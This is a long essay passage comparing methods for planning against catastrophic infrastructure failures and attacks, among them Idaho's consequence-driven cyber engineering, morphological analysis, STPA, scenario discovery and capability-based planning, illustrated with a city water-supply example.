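Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, developed Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), a method for defending against hackers who want to cause physical damage. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), a guide to the method, tells planners to assume that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and can afford whatever the attack requires. Planners therefore don't need to estimate the chance of a break-in.

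The first of CCE's four phases sets the level of damage that the organisation could not bear. The team of engineers and security staff then lists events that would cross that level, drawing on past accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks, and drops any that a hacker could not cause. They score the rest from 0 to 5 on six criteria, none of which is likelihood: the area affected, the length of the outage, the number of systems hit, confidence in the system after repair, safety and cost. In the sample weighting, the first three criteria count triple, the next two double and cost once, so the maximum score is 70.

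Freeman and colleagues apply this to a real accident at a new power plant, where a power interruption shut down the control system and a steam turbine lost its lubricating oil. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income another $30 million. The event scores 38 out of 70, or 54%.

These scores have some of the faults of a likelihood-impact grid. With the sample weights, an event that killed several people but did no other harm would get 10 points, while an outage of more than a month with no other effects would get 15. Freeman and colleagues tell organisations to choose their own weights, which is reasonable because engineers can't settle how many deaths are as bad as a month without electricity.

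In the second phase, the team collects everything it can about the systems involved in the worst events, including their suppliers, contractors and manuals. This information would be very useful to an attacker, so the team has to agree how to protect it before collecting anything.

In the third phase the team uses this material to plan the attack. It looks for choke points, the steps that all the possible routes share, and lists what an attacker would need along the way, such as a particular manual or a copy of a controller to practise on. Trying to obtain some of these things can give the attacker away. If a stranger tries to buy the controller, the company has a warning sign that it would not otherwise have known to look for. The 9/11 Commission thought the CIA should have carried out much the same exercise for hijacked aircraft.

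In the fourth phase, the team looks first for protections, which make it impossible to cause the event by digital means. Suppose a computer controls the pump that fills a storage tank, and an overflow would be disastrous. Engineers can put a float switch in the tank that physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. A hacker who takes over the computer then can't make the tank overflow. Where no protection is practical, the team turns to mitigations, which help staff detect an attack, contain it or recover from it. In this phase, the team also uses reports of what real attackers have done to help decide which fixes to make first.

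Detection still has some value, even in a method that assumes the attacker gets in. Hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015. One Ukrainian power company had found intruders in its network months earlier and taken action. It failed to remove them completely, but Freeman and colleagues think its response may have spared it. None of the companies that lost power had noticed anything.

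Some critics of CCE share its starting point. Dale Peterson's *Consequence and INL's CCE* (2021) praises much of the method but expresses disappointment that it is not mainly a way of reducing consequences. The criticism has merit, because a float switch prevents one way of causing an overflow, whereas a wall around the tank would limit the damage from any overflow, including one caused by a stuck switch.

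Most of the evidence that CCE works comes from the laboratory. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), which the laboratory published, reports that the project began in 2016 with $300,000 and has received more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018. A first trial with the utility Florida Power and Light changed how the company ran its digital systems, and the laboratory has since carried out more than 35 training and security projects. These figures show that utilities and the government find the method useful enough to pay for, but they don't measure how many attacks or outages it has prevented.

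### Fukushima and the limits of a design basis

Nuclear engineers use a design basis for natural hazards as well as for attackers. The original design basis for tsunamis at Fukushima Daiichi was about 3 metres, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company had raised it to about 6 metres by 2009. The main reactor buildings stood roughly 10 metres above the sea. The company's 2008 estimate of more than 15 metres drew on a government panel's view that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. That included the stretch near the plant, where records showed no such earthquake. Managers who wanted further study were therefore arguing about how likely an unprecedented event was.

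A planner working backwards would have started with melting fuel. Fuel melts if cooling fails for long enough, and cooling at Fukushima depended on electricity. Most of the emergency generators and much of the switchgear were in basements, where a flood would disable them together. One air-cooled generator higher up survived, and operators used it to help save two of the six reactors. Moving more of the equipment uphill or fitting watertight doors would probably have cost far less than a new sea wall, and managers could have done either without first agreeing on the height of the wave.

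This is easy to say in hindsight. Japanese engineers already knew that a plant without power would eventually melt down, but under Japan's safety guidelines, designers did not have to plan for a long loss of power, on the assumption that the lines would soon be restored or the generators started. Regulators had recognized the consequence but dismissed it as too unlikely. Starting from consequences would not have helped much while that guideline was in force.

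In March 2012 the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to prepare for events "beyond the design basis". Operators bought portable pumps and generators, and the industry set up depots in Memphis and Phoenix to send more to any plant within about a day. The equipment is for a plant that has lost its normal power and cooling, whatever the cause. The permanent rule, adopted in 2019, requires operators to protect this equipment only against natural hazards no larger than those in the plant's design basis, so a larger flood could in principle destroy it. The regulator considers such floods plant by plant.

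### "Everything is vulnerable"

Defenders of intelligence-led planning object that every system is vulnerable to somebody, so a list of weaknesses never ends. According to Oberhaus, Idaho's researchers also decided, after years of closing security holes in energy systems, that patching all of them was impossible, and this led them to CCE. They listed unacceptable losses instead, of which there are far fewer. For instance, a natural gas company wanted to know how a hacker could interrupt enough gas to affect electricity production. The team analysed thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. The company's many other weaknesses could not cause that loss.

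The length of the list depends on the threshold planners choose. One sample threshold in the CCE guide is a repair bill of more than $1 million, which a large utility might exceed several times in a stormy winter. Setting the threshold at bankruptcy would leave only a few events. Planners may also be tempted to set it so high that nothing needs fixing.

Even a short list doesn't tell planners how much to spend on each item. If they look only at the size of the loss, a big enough catastrophe justifies any expense. McGill and colleagues need a rate of attacks for this reason, and CCE leaves the decision to senior managers after a cost-benefit review. Planners can avoid some of this difficulty by asking how likely the loss would have to be for a defence to pay for itself. They then need only judge whether the true probability is higher or lower, which is sometimes much easier than estimating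 it.

### Working back from a dry city

The water planner might begin with four losses that the city could not accept:

| Loss | What would produce it | Measures that work for several causes |
|---|---|---|
| Half the city dry for three weeks | The trunk main breaks and replacement pipe takes weeks to arrive | A second main; spare pipe in store |
| Pumps stop across the city | The control system or the power supply fails | Hand switches; generators |
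| Treatment stops | The only chemical supplier fails | A larger stock; a second supplier |
| Unsafe water reaches homes unnoticed | Dosing goes wrong, or someone contaminates a reservoir | A physical limit on dosing pumps; separate quality alarms |

The engineering consultancy West Yost has been adapting the Idaho method to water companies in this way (*Consequence Driving Cyber Informed Engineering CCE*). Its version keeps modern automation but adds hard-wired switches, so that staff can continue supplying drinking water if hackers take over the control system. If the city is planning a new pumping station, the planner can include these switches in the specification. In *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems*, Idaho National Laboratory and West Yost describe a procedure for new and existing systems.

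Running the pumps by hand was also the planner's response to the ransomware gang. It would help against the foreign military, for which the evidence of intent had suggested no clear response. But the table of losses would not have prompted the planner to cancel the dismissed contractor's pass that afternoon.

Suppose that a second trunk main would cost £300,000 a year over its life, and that three weeks without water in half the city would cost £600 million. The second main pays for itself if it prevents at least one such outage every 2,000 years on average. Engineers may well judge that corrosion and careless digging alone would cause outages more often than that, in which case the planner can justify the money without estimating the probability of sabotage. Spending to prevent the contamination of a reservoir is harder to justify this way, because there may be no comparable record of accidents.

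The planner still has to consider sabotage when choosing a route for the second main. If each pipe has a 1 in 50 chance of a long failure in a given year and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same year about once in 2,500 years. But the cheapest route may take both pipes across the same bridge, where a saboteur could cut them on the same night. The planner can reduce that risk by sending the second main over a different bridge, without knowing who the saboteur would be.

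## The case for generating scenarios systematically

The water planner noticed that both trunk mains might cross the same bridge. A busier planner might have missed this, because neither a table of adversaries nor a list of losses requires planners to check which things could fail together. Structured scenario methods, which generate possible events by a set procedure, are meant to make such discoveries depend less on luck.

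People use the word "scenario" loosely. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The Current state of scenario development*, repeat another futurist's complaint that confusion over definitions and methods keeps scenarios from reaching a wider audience. This section distinguishes scenarios written as stories from scenarios generated by a procedure, because an outsider can check what was left out only when there is a procedure to examine.

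### Kahn, Wack and the scenario as a story

Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist, made scenarios a planning tool at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. He wrote out how a nuclear war might start, what each side would do next and how it might stop, so that officials could see the decisions they would face along the way. Many officials had treated nuclear war as a single event too terrible to think about. Kahn's book *On Escalation* (1965) contains a ladder of 44 steps from a political crisis to all-out nuclear war.

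Pierre Wack and his colleagues adapted the technique for Shell in the early 1970s. Oil had been cheap for years, and Shell's managers expected it to stay cheap. Wack's team looked at the market from the producing countries' side and saw that some would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, which gave them a reason to leave oil in the ground. The team's scenarios described the price jump that would follow. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output, and by January the price had roughly quadrupled. Business writers usually credit the scenarios for Shell's quick response, though nobody knows how Shell would have done without them. Wack was more interested in changing managers' assumptions than in forecasting. He later wrote that his team's first scenarios, which mostly put numbers on uncertainties the managers already recognised, had been little help with decisions.

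Stories are good for this kind of persuasion and for training. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review of Britain's national risk assessment, recommends them for both. It describes an exercise called "grim storytelling", in which people practise making decisions when every option turns out badly.

Writing stories about the future is a poor way to find overlooked threats. Planners often pick two large uncertainties, cross them in a two-by-two grid and write a story for each cell. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) argues that this method works best for slow trends such as population change, and that planners should add shocks that break the trends, such as a solar flare that knocks out satellites. The advice is reasonable, but planners still have to think of the shocks themselves. The Royal Academy of Engineering also warns that people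 who read a set of scenarios may assume that no other futures are possible.

### Morphological analysis

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis from the 1940s and used it on problems as different as classifying astronomical objects and designing rocket engines. He wanted to set out every possible solution to a problem before rejecting any. In the 1990s the Swedish Defence Research Agency wrote software for the method, because large problems are nearly impossible to work through by hand.

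*General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) describes how the agency applied the method to Sweden's bomb shelters, whose cost and purpose came into question after the Cold War. The team first chose the dimensions of the problem, such as which places should have priority and what general policy to follow, and then listed the possible values of each. Six of the dimensions, with three or four values each, gave 2,304 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4).

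Many of these combinations are inconsistent. If everyone gets the same quality of shelter, for instance, the state can't build shelters only in the largest cities. The team compared the values two at a time and deleted every combination that contained an incompatible pair.

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, distinguishes between pairs that are logically contradictory, pairs that are impossible or very unlikely in practice, and pairs that people merely think undesirable. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, objected to giving a fire station specialised equipment for chemical accidents without training its crew to use it. That would be bad policy, but it is possible and had caused problems before, so a planner looking for weaknesses should keep it in. Ritchey advises teams to settle which pairs are possible before they discuss which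 are desirable.

The water planner could try a small version with four dimensions of three values each:

| What fails | Cause | How long homes are dry | Help from neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk main | Flood | Less than a day | Available |
| Pumps | Accident or wear | One to seven days | Roads are closed |
| Water treatment | Hacker | More than a week | They have the same failure |

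Taking one value from each column gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. The columns also contain 54 pairs of values to check. Suppose the planner finds four of the pairs inconsistent:

| Inconsistent pair | Planner's reason | Further combinations deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk main; less than a day | Even a temporary repair takes longer | 9 |
| Trunk main; hacker | Nobody can break an iron pipe from a keyboard | 6 |
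| Flood; less than a day | Equipment has to dry out first | 6 |
| Trunk main; neighbours have the same failure | Each city has its own main | 4 |

That leaves 56 combinations, which is still too many to study closely. The planner can take a sample, and ten combinations are enough to include each of the 50 remaining pairs at least once if the planner chooses them carefully. (Software testers use the same trick to avoid testing every combination of settings.)

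The planner could include among those ten combinations an accidental failure of water treatment that lasts more than a week while neighbouring cities have the same failure. A fire at the factory that makes the treatment chemical could cause this if the neighbours buy from the same factory. In June 2021 an electrical failure at a chlorine factory in Longview, Washington, left water utilities across the north-western United States short of chlorine at the same time.

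No list of threats would have included this event, since nobody intends it. The planner's table of losses did include the failure of the chemical supplier, with a larger stock or a second supplier as possible remedies. In the new combination, the larger stock is probably the better choice, because every city in the region will be trying to buy from the same second supplier after the factory burns down.

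### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers have used a different structure, the fault tree, since the 1960s. They start from the event they want to avoid and work backwards through its possible causes. They join causes with AND if all of them have to occur and with OR if any one would be enough.

Suppose that the city's pumps stop if the control system fails, or if the power supply and the generator both fail. In a given year the chance of a long power cut is 1 in 20, the chance that the generator then fails is 1 in 10, and the chance that the control system fails is 1 in 500. The chance that the pumps stop is then about 0.7%:

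$$\left(\tfrac{1}{20} \times \tfrac{1}{10}\right) + \tfrac{1}{500} \approx 0.007$$

An event tree runs forwards from a single failure, such as a power cut, through a series of yes-or-no questions. Does the generator start? If not, does the water in the reservoirs last until the power returns? If not, can tankers reach the hospitals? Three such questions give at most eight paths, each with a different outcome. Both kinds of tree are useful for unprecedented events because engineers can use the failure rates of parts that have failed many times to work out the chance of an accident that has never happened.

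The calculation holds only if the parts fail independently. If the generator is in the same basement as the switchgear, a flood will disable both, as happened at Fukushima, and multiplying 1 in 20 by 1 in 10 gives a probability that is far too low.

Tracing these dependencies is much harder for a whole country. A study for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, described by the Royal Academy of Engineering, modelled each individual failure in the electricity and digital networks, whatever its cause, and followed the effects into water, rail and road. Nobody had good data on which installations depended on which, so the modellers mostly assumed that each depended on whatever was nearby. Because the model tested failures one at a time, it would miss the simultaneous loss of two mains on the same bridge.

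### STPA: asking how each command could go wrong

Fault trees suit accidents in which something breaks, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many modern accidents happen while every part is working as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill, although no part of the ferries or the cars had failed. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived.

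A more expensive example is the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded. This was normal, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding such accidents in advance. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. For a water company, a loss might be people falling ill and the state untreated water in the mains. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, which include people and organisations as well as software. Each controller gives commands and receives information about the results.

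In the third step, the analysts take every command and ask how it could cause harm. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways, which the water planner could apply to the software that adds chlorine:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed | Water reaches homes with no chlorine in it |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | Chlorine builds up in standing water and reaches the first homes when the flow resumes |
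| It comes too early or too late | Chlorine dosing starts an hour after the water starts flowing |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The dose returns to normal before a batch of dirty water has passed |

Finally, the analysts look for reasons why each of these might happen. For example, a repair crew might send the water through a bypass pipe for an afternoon. The flow meter on the usual pipe would correctly show no flow, and the software would stop adding chlorine, as designed. Untreated water would then flow toward the city even though no part had failed and the crew had followed its instructions, so a fault tree built only from broken parts would not include this accident.

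For a treatment works with 30 such commands, the analysts have 120 questions to answer, and a reviewer can see at once whether they skipped any. Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent experiments would be better evidence, because Leveson invented the method.

### Scenario discovery

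Scenario discovery is a way to find the conditions under which a given plan would fail. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert, researchers at RAND, set out the method in a 2010 paper, and Bryant (2009) describes the steps in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*. Analysts build a computer model, run the plan through it hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and mark the futures in which the plan does badly. An algorithm then searches for a short description of those futures, which Bryant calls a "box". For the water planner, a box might be "demand is more than 10% above today's and repairs take more than twelve days".

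The algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice, such as those with the lowest demand, so that a larger share of what remains is bad. Analysts judge the remaining set, called a box, by its coverage, the share of all bad futures that fall inside it, and its density, the share of futures inside it that are bad. They also want the box to be defined by few conditions, because a long list is hard to remember.

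EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software guide, reruns the data from the 2010 paper, which tested an American renewable energy policy in 882 simulated futures. The policy came out as too expensive in 89 of them. A box with three conditions contains 95 futures, of which 68 are bad:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{68}{89} = 76\%, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{68}{95} = 72\%$$

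The policy tends to become too expensive when plant material for fuel is scarce, the alternative to it costs a lot, and customers hardly cut their use when prices rise. An earlier box with six conditions contained 45 futures, all of them bad, but missed 44 other bad ones. The simpler box, with three conditions, still misses 21 bad futures. The algorithm could not find a good description of these, so a planner who remembers only the three conditions would have no warning of them.

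Water companies have used the method. *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* (Groves, Bloom and colleagues, 2013) tested the plans of an agency in the foothills of California's Sierra Nevada. In the eastern part of the agency's area, the plans failed in conditions only slightly drier than those in the historical record, even with new supplies.

Some models take hours per run, which limits how many futures analysts can try. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, trained a faster statistical model on a limited number of runs and used it to label many more futures. This cut the number of runs needed by 75% on average. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, ran behavioural experiments on whether such scenarios help people make decisions.

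### A list that other people can check

All four methods make planners declare what they have covered, and I think this is the best argument for them.

A colleague who reads the planner's grid can point out that it has no value for drought, or ask why a hacker can't break the trunk main, and the planner has to answer. If the planner had written only four stories about the city's water, the colleague could say only that they seem incomplete.

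Ritchey has taken this further. He gave the same grid to different groups, compared the pairs they deleted, and brought the groups together to discuss the differences. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list no more than about seven to ten dangerous states at the start, partly because gaps are harder to spot in a long list.

A grid also includes combinations regardless of whether they have ever happened or anyone wants them to happen. The 9/11 Commission wanted government to make the exercise of imagination routine, and working through 54 pairs of values does that.

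### The dimensions decide what planners can find

Every combination in the water planner's grid leaves homes without water, so the grid can't produce a scenario in which water reaches homes but makes people ill. It also can't produce a scenario involving the dismissed contractor, because a hacker is the only deliberate cause it includes. The other methods are also limited to what their users include. Fault trees contain only the causes that engineers put in them, STPA covers only the controllers that analysts draw, and scenario discovery varies only what is in the model.

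Defenders reply that planners can revise the dimensions, and usually do. Ritchey expects the first attempt to expose vague or missing values, and treats the work as a cycle. But although a planner can easily add a column for water quality, somebody first has to know that bad water is a danger. These methods are therefore much better at finding new combinations of familiar things than at finding a kind of harm that nobody yet understands. They are still very useful, because many catastrophes do combine familiar things.

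### Too many combinations

The full version of the Swedish shelter study had ten dimensions and more than 500,000 combinations. Reality Studies' *Polycritical Foresight* notes a common complaint that work on the future overwhelms decision-makers with possibilities.

The number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Nine dimensions with four values each give 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs, which a group can check in a few days. Ritchey (2009), in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis*, reports that checking pairs can remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations in a typical grid. Even a 99% reduction would leave 5,000 combinations out of 500,000, so Ritchey's teams fix one or two values on a computer and look at what remains possible, for example which kinds of shelter programme are compatible with equal quality for everyone.

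The reply is weakest for the distant future. Ritchey concedes that grids for long-term scenarios often keep a large share of their combinations, because planners can rule out few with confidence. Planners then have to take a sample, and can easily pick the combinations they would have thought of anyway. A fixed sampling rule, such as covering every pair of values in the grid, prevents some of this. Planners can also group combinations that call for the same preparations. A tanker, for example, is useful in many of them.

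### Who decides what is plausible?

The people who delete the pairs are the ones whose imagination was in doubt. Wrongly deleting just one pair of values from two four-value dimensions would remove 144 of the 2,304 combinations in the Swedish grid. American aviation officials made this sort of mistake about suicide hijackings before September 2001.

Ritchey answers that teams should mark far-fetched pairs differently from impossible ones, and can label as a "wild card" anything that a new technology might make possible. Ritchey also recommends that teams record the reason for each deletion when they make it, and that an outsider with no stake in the result run the meetings. These precautions are sensible, but even an outsider who asks good questions can't supply engineering knowledge that nobody in the room has.

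The water planner deleted "trunk main; hacker" on the grounds that nobody can break an iron pipe remotely. An engineer may well object, because slamming a large valve shut or stopping the pumps abruptly sends a surge of pressure through the water that can burst a pipe, and a hacker who controls the valves and pumps could do this on purpose. If neighbouring cities use the same control software, the hacker could burst their mains too, so "each city has its own main" is no longer a good reason for deleting the second pair. Restoring both pairs increases the grid from 56 combinations to 66. One of the ten added combinations is a hacker who breaks the trunk mains of several cities at once and leaves them all without water for more than a week.

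## The case for preparing capabilities instead of predicting threats

The water planner's grid now has 66 combinations, and the city can't afford a separate plan for each. It may not need separate plans, because tankers would help in most of the combinations. Capability-based planning relies on such overlaps, and much of the method comes from American defence planning.

### The Pentagon's two wars

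For nearly forty years from the early 1960s, American defence planners decided what forces they needed by imagining one or two particular wars in detail. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), the RAND analyst Paul Davis calls this a trick that worked because the Soviet Union was such a large and varied opponent that forces able to fight it could do many other things too. After the Cold War, planners imagined wars against Iraq and North Korea instead, and assumed larger enemy forces than either country was likely to have.

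Davis proposed planning for a wide range of challenges within a budget that forces choices. He thinks the common contrast between this and planning against threats is a misunderstanding, because nobody would spend nearly $400 billion a year, as the Pentagon then did, just in case some threat turned up somewhere. He objected to planners fixing on a few exact scenarios, down to the days of warning, and treating them as the wars that would happen. He therefore disagrees with intelligence-led planners less than it first appears.

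He compares the work to design. People building a house put in plenty of electrical sockets without knowing what they will plug into them. A helicopter designer can't know where the aircraft will fly, but one who has thought about mountains and deserts will allow for dust that wears away the blades.

Davis begins with a list of fifteen possible conflicts, from an invasion of Kuwait to an attack on Latin American drug lords, and picks out demanding missions that could arise in several of them. One such mission is to stop an invading army within about 100 kilometres. Analysts then vary the army's speed, its size and how long its air defences hold out, to find the conditions under which a given defending force would succeed. An army moving at 70 kilometres a day covers the distance in about a day and a half. A headquarters set up after the invasion starts would probably be too late, so the analysts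 add a permanent one to the list of things to buy.

Davis suggests choosing among such purchases by scoring each against several goals, weighting the goals and comparing the total with the cost. In his invented example, a package of small bombs raises the score from 5.0 to 6.2 for $50 million, and ranks far above a $2 billion surveillance and communications package that raises it to 7.0. However, Davis divides the whole score by the cost, so a $10 million purchase that improved nothing would rank first. Planners who use his method would do better to divide only the improvement by the cost, which leaves the ranking in his example unchanged.

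### Robust decision making

Davis's RAND colleagues Lempert, Popper and Bankes worked on a similar problem over much longer periods. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), they argued that a policy tuned to the best available forecast may fail when the forecast is wrong. They preferred a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many futures and by the standards of people with different values. Analysts use a computer to search a large set of futures for those in which a proposed strategy fails, as in scenario discovery, which Lempert later helped to develop. They then revise the strategy and search again.

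"Reasonably well" needs a measure, and Lempert and colleagues use regret: how much worse a strategy turns out than the best one available for the future that actually arrives. If $L(s,f)$ is the loss from strategy $s$ in future $f$, then

$$\text{Regret}(s,f) = L(s,f) - \min_{s'} L(s',f)$$

Suppose the water planner is considering three causes of a long outage. The specific plan is to separate the pump controls from the office network and practise running the pumps by hand. The general capability is a fleet of tankers, with drivers and filling points. Both options cost the same. The losses below are invented and include that cost. They are in millions of pounds, with regrets in brackets.

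| | Hacker stops the pumps | Trunk main breaks | Treatment chemical runs out | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific plan | 10 (0) | 90 (50) | 90 (50) | 50 |
| General capability | 30 (20) | 40 (0) | 40 (0) | 20 |
| No preparation | 80 (70) | 90 (50) | 100 (60) | 70 |

The statistician Leonard Savage described a rule called minimax regret, under which people who have only a vague idea of the probabilities choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In this example, that option is the general capability. If the hacker attacks, the city will be only £20 million worse off than if it had bought the other plan.

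### When good intelligence should win

Now suppose the planner does have a probability, $p$, that the hacker will be the cause. The specific plan's expected loss is $10p + 90(1-p)$ and the general capability's is $30p + 40(1-p)$. The specific plan is better when

$$90 - 80p < 40 - 10p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 71\%$$

The specific plan is the better of the two if hackers would cause more than 71% of long outages. The threshold applies to that share, not to the chance of an attack, so it would be the same even if long outages came only once in two centuries.

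Intelligence can sometimes pass that test. A planner who initially considers the three causes equally likely needs evidence that is five times as probable if the hacker will be the cause as if he won't. Reports that a gang has damaged pump controls at several similar utilities might be that strong. A planner who initially gives the hacker a 1% chance, as many would for an attack nobody has ever attempted, needs evidence that is about 250 times as probable, and very few intelligence reports are that strong.

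Minimax regret does not use such evidence. Even at a 99% chance of the hacker, it selects the tankers, although their expected loss is about £30 million against £11 million for the specific plan. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that Savage himself saw several faults in the rule, including that unlikely disasters can influence it too much. They use regret mainly to find a strategy's weak points. They recommend that analysts who assign probabilities to the futures ask how far those would have to change to alter the decision. In the water example the decision changes at 71%, and the planner can ask the police whether the probability is above or below that.

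### Signposts

The planner can also buy the tankers now and reconsider later. Lempert and colleagues favour deciding in advance what would change a strategy, and they borrow the term "signpost" from another RAND method for an observation that should prompt planners to change course. The planner might write down that the city will fit hand switches within six months if hackers damage the pumps of any utility with the same control software. A signpost resembles one of Grabo's indicators, except that managers have already agreed how to respond to it.

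In climate policy, for example, *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a "safety valve" that ensures emissions fall but keeps the reductions from becoming too expensive.

But signposts give managers an excuse to delay. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers can pretend to be flexible in order to leave hard choices to somebody else. Signposts can also appear too late for preparations that take a long time. If a second trunk main takes five years to build, a signpost that appears when the first main starts to crack is not much use.

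### Fifteen scenarios and 37 capabilities

In December 2003 a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set a national goal for preparedness for terrorism and other disasters. DHS adapted Davis's process. According to *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, officials began with fifteen National Planning Scenarios that the White House's Homeland Security Council had drawn up. They listed the tasks people would have to do in each scenario and removed the duplicates, which left over 1,600. They judged about 300 of these critical and identified 36 capabilities that would cover them. For example, providing immunisations in the flu pandemic scenario is part of a capability called mass prophylaxis, which means getting preventive treatment to everyone affected in time.

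By the time of the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) *Target Capabilities List* (2007), there were 37 capabilities and nearly 4,800 tasks. Planners could measure many of them. Sample targets include notifying people within 15 minutes of an order to stay indoors and completing an evacuation within 72 hours when there is advance warning. DHS had groups suggest how much of each capability the country needed, and told them not to be limited by what the country already had. It called the results ideals and did not expect any one city to reach them all without help from its neighbours.

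Twelve of the fifteen scenarios were terrorist attacks. The others were an earthquake, a hurricane and the pandemic. Floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, were missing. Some state and local officials told GAO that the scenarios did not seem to reflect any assessment of risk. DHS replied that it wanted a small set that would test every kind of response, and had never meant the scenarios as a ranking. The Council had left out events that responders already handled well or that needed no extra capabilities. DHS later explained that most of the scenarios involved terrorism because the country had less experience with it.

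The auditors' own analysis partly supports DHS. They found that 30 of the 36 capabilities were useful for all kinds of disaster. For example, a crew at a burst chlorine tank does much the same work whether the cause was a bomb or a bad weld. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, who have piloted the approach for AI, still think the scenarios skewed the list (*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026). The auditors' count can't settle whether they did, because it leaves out any capabilities that a flood or long drought scenario might have added. The question matters now that Britain has its own National Capabilities Assessment.

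Funding was more clearly tilted towards terrorism. Many local fire, police and health workers told the auditors that federal programmes did too little about natural disasters such as floods, according to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005). The scenarios were not the only reason, since the law and the president both required DHS to give terrorism special emphasis.

### Every list of scenarios has weights

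Critics of capability-based planning say that planners return to prediction when they choose scenarios. Davis largely concedes the point. He thinks serious planning needs concrete cases and people worry more creatively about a situation that seems real. The choice of scenario also determines how much of a capability is needed. Suppose the city has 500,000 people, each needs 10 litres of water a day for drinking and cooking, and a tanker can deliver 100,000 litres a day. The city needs five tankers if one district of 50,000 people has no water, and fifty if nobody does.

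Counting each scenario once weights each kind of event by its share of the list, although planners who distrust probabilities often call the result unweighted. In the National Planning Scenarios, terrorism's share was 80%. Counting the three water futures equally gives an average loss of £63 million for the specific plan and £37 million for the tankers. Suppose a planner then splits the hacker future into six versions, one for each pumping station, with the same losses in each. Hackers now make up six of eight futures, or 75%, and the averages become £30 million and £32.5 million. The specific plan now has the lower average loss, although nobody has learned anything new about hackers.

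Duplicate futures don't change which option minimax regret favors, but a single extreme future can. Suppose someone adds a future in which hackers stop the pumps in every city in the region, so the planner can't borrow or hire extra tankers. The losses are 20 with the specific plan, 90 with the general capability (the tankers) and 110 with no preparation. The tankers' largest regret rises from 20 to 70 while the specific plan's stays at 50, so minimax regret now favors the specific plan.

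Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than miss an important one, and then closely examine any that determine the result. That order seems right. They also say that decision-makers should know by the end which futures their choice treats as unimportant. The planner who buys tankers can at least record a regional attack as one of them.

### Where general preparation is too thin

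Some emergencies need tools that have no other use. Victims of a chemical attack may die unless someone decontaminates them quickly, and an ordinary fire crew may not have the equipment. Twelve of the fire, police and other departments that GAO interviewed named radiological and biological attacks among the events they were least prepared for. The Department of Homeland Security's solution was to base specialised teams mainly in larger places and lend them out. This is reasonable for a team that lifts heavy concrete off trapped people, if those people can survive until it arrives, but it helps much less when victims have only minutes to live without treatment.

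General capabilities also tend to be designed for use after a disaster. All the prevention capabilities on the American list concerned terrorism, because there is no known way to prevent a hurricane. If a catastrophe would be too large for any response, money is better spent on preventing it than on response equipment such as tankers.

### What the city would buy

The American list has several headings that a water planner could borrow, including laboratory testing, public warning, the distribution of critical supplies and the restoration of "lifelines" such as water and power. The planner could then check which preparations would help in which events:

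| Preparation | Trunk main breaks | Hacker stops the pumps | Chemical runs out across the region | Reservoir contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tankers | Yes | Yes | Only with clean water from outside the region | Yes, if filled elsewhere |
| A way to reach every household with advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rapid water testing | Yes, after the repair | When supply resumes | Yes | Only for substances the laboratory tests for |
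| Hand-operated pumps | No | Yes | No | No |
| Spare pipe and a repair crew | Yes | No | No | No |

The household warnings are the easiest choice, since they help in all four events and are probably cheap. The tankers come next, along with an agreement to fill them outside the region. The planner might not have thought of that agreement without considering the chemical shortage in the third column.

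The last two rows are specific plans, and each needs its own evidence. The repair logs contain the evidence for the spare pipe, but for the hand-operated pumps the planner has to go back to the police and ask about the gang.

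## Can a likelihood be put on an event that has never happened?

The police can tell the water planner what the gang has done at other utilities, but not how often a gang cuts off a whole city for three weeks, because they know of no case. Planners who start from intelligence would estimate the chance anyway, because they need it to rank threats. Planners who use the other three approaches mostly try to manage without an estimate.

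### What eighty quiet years can show

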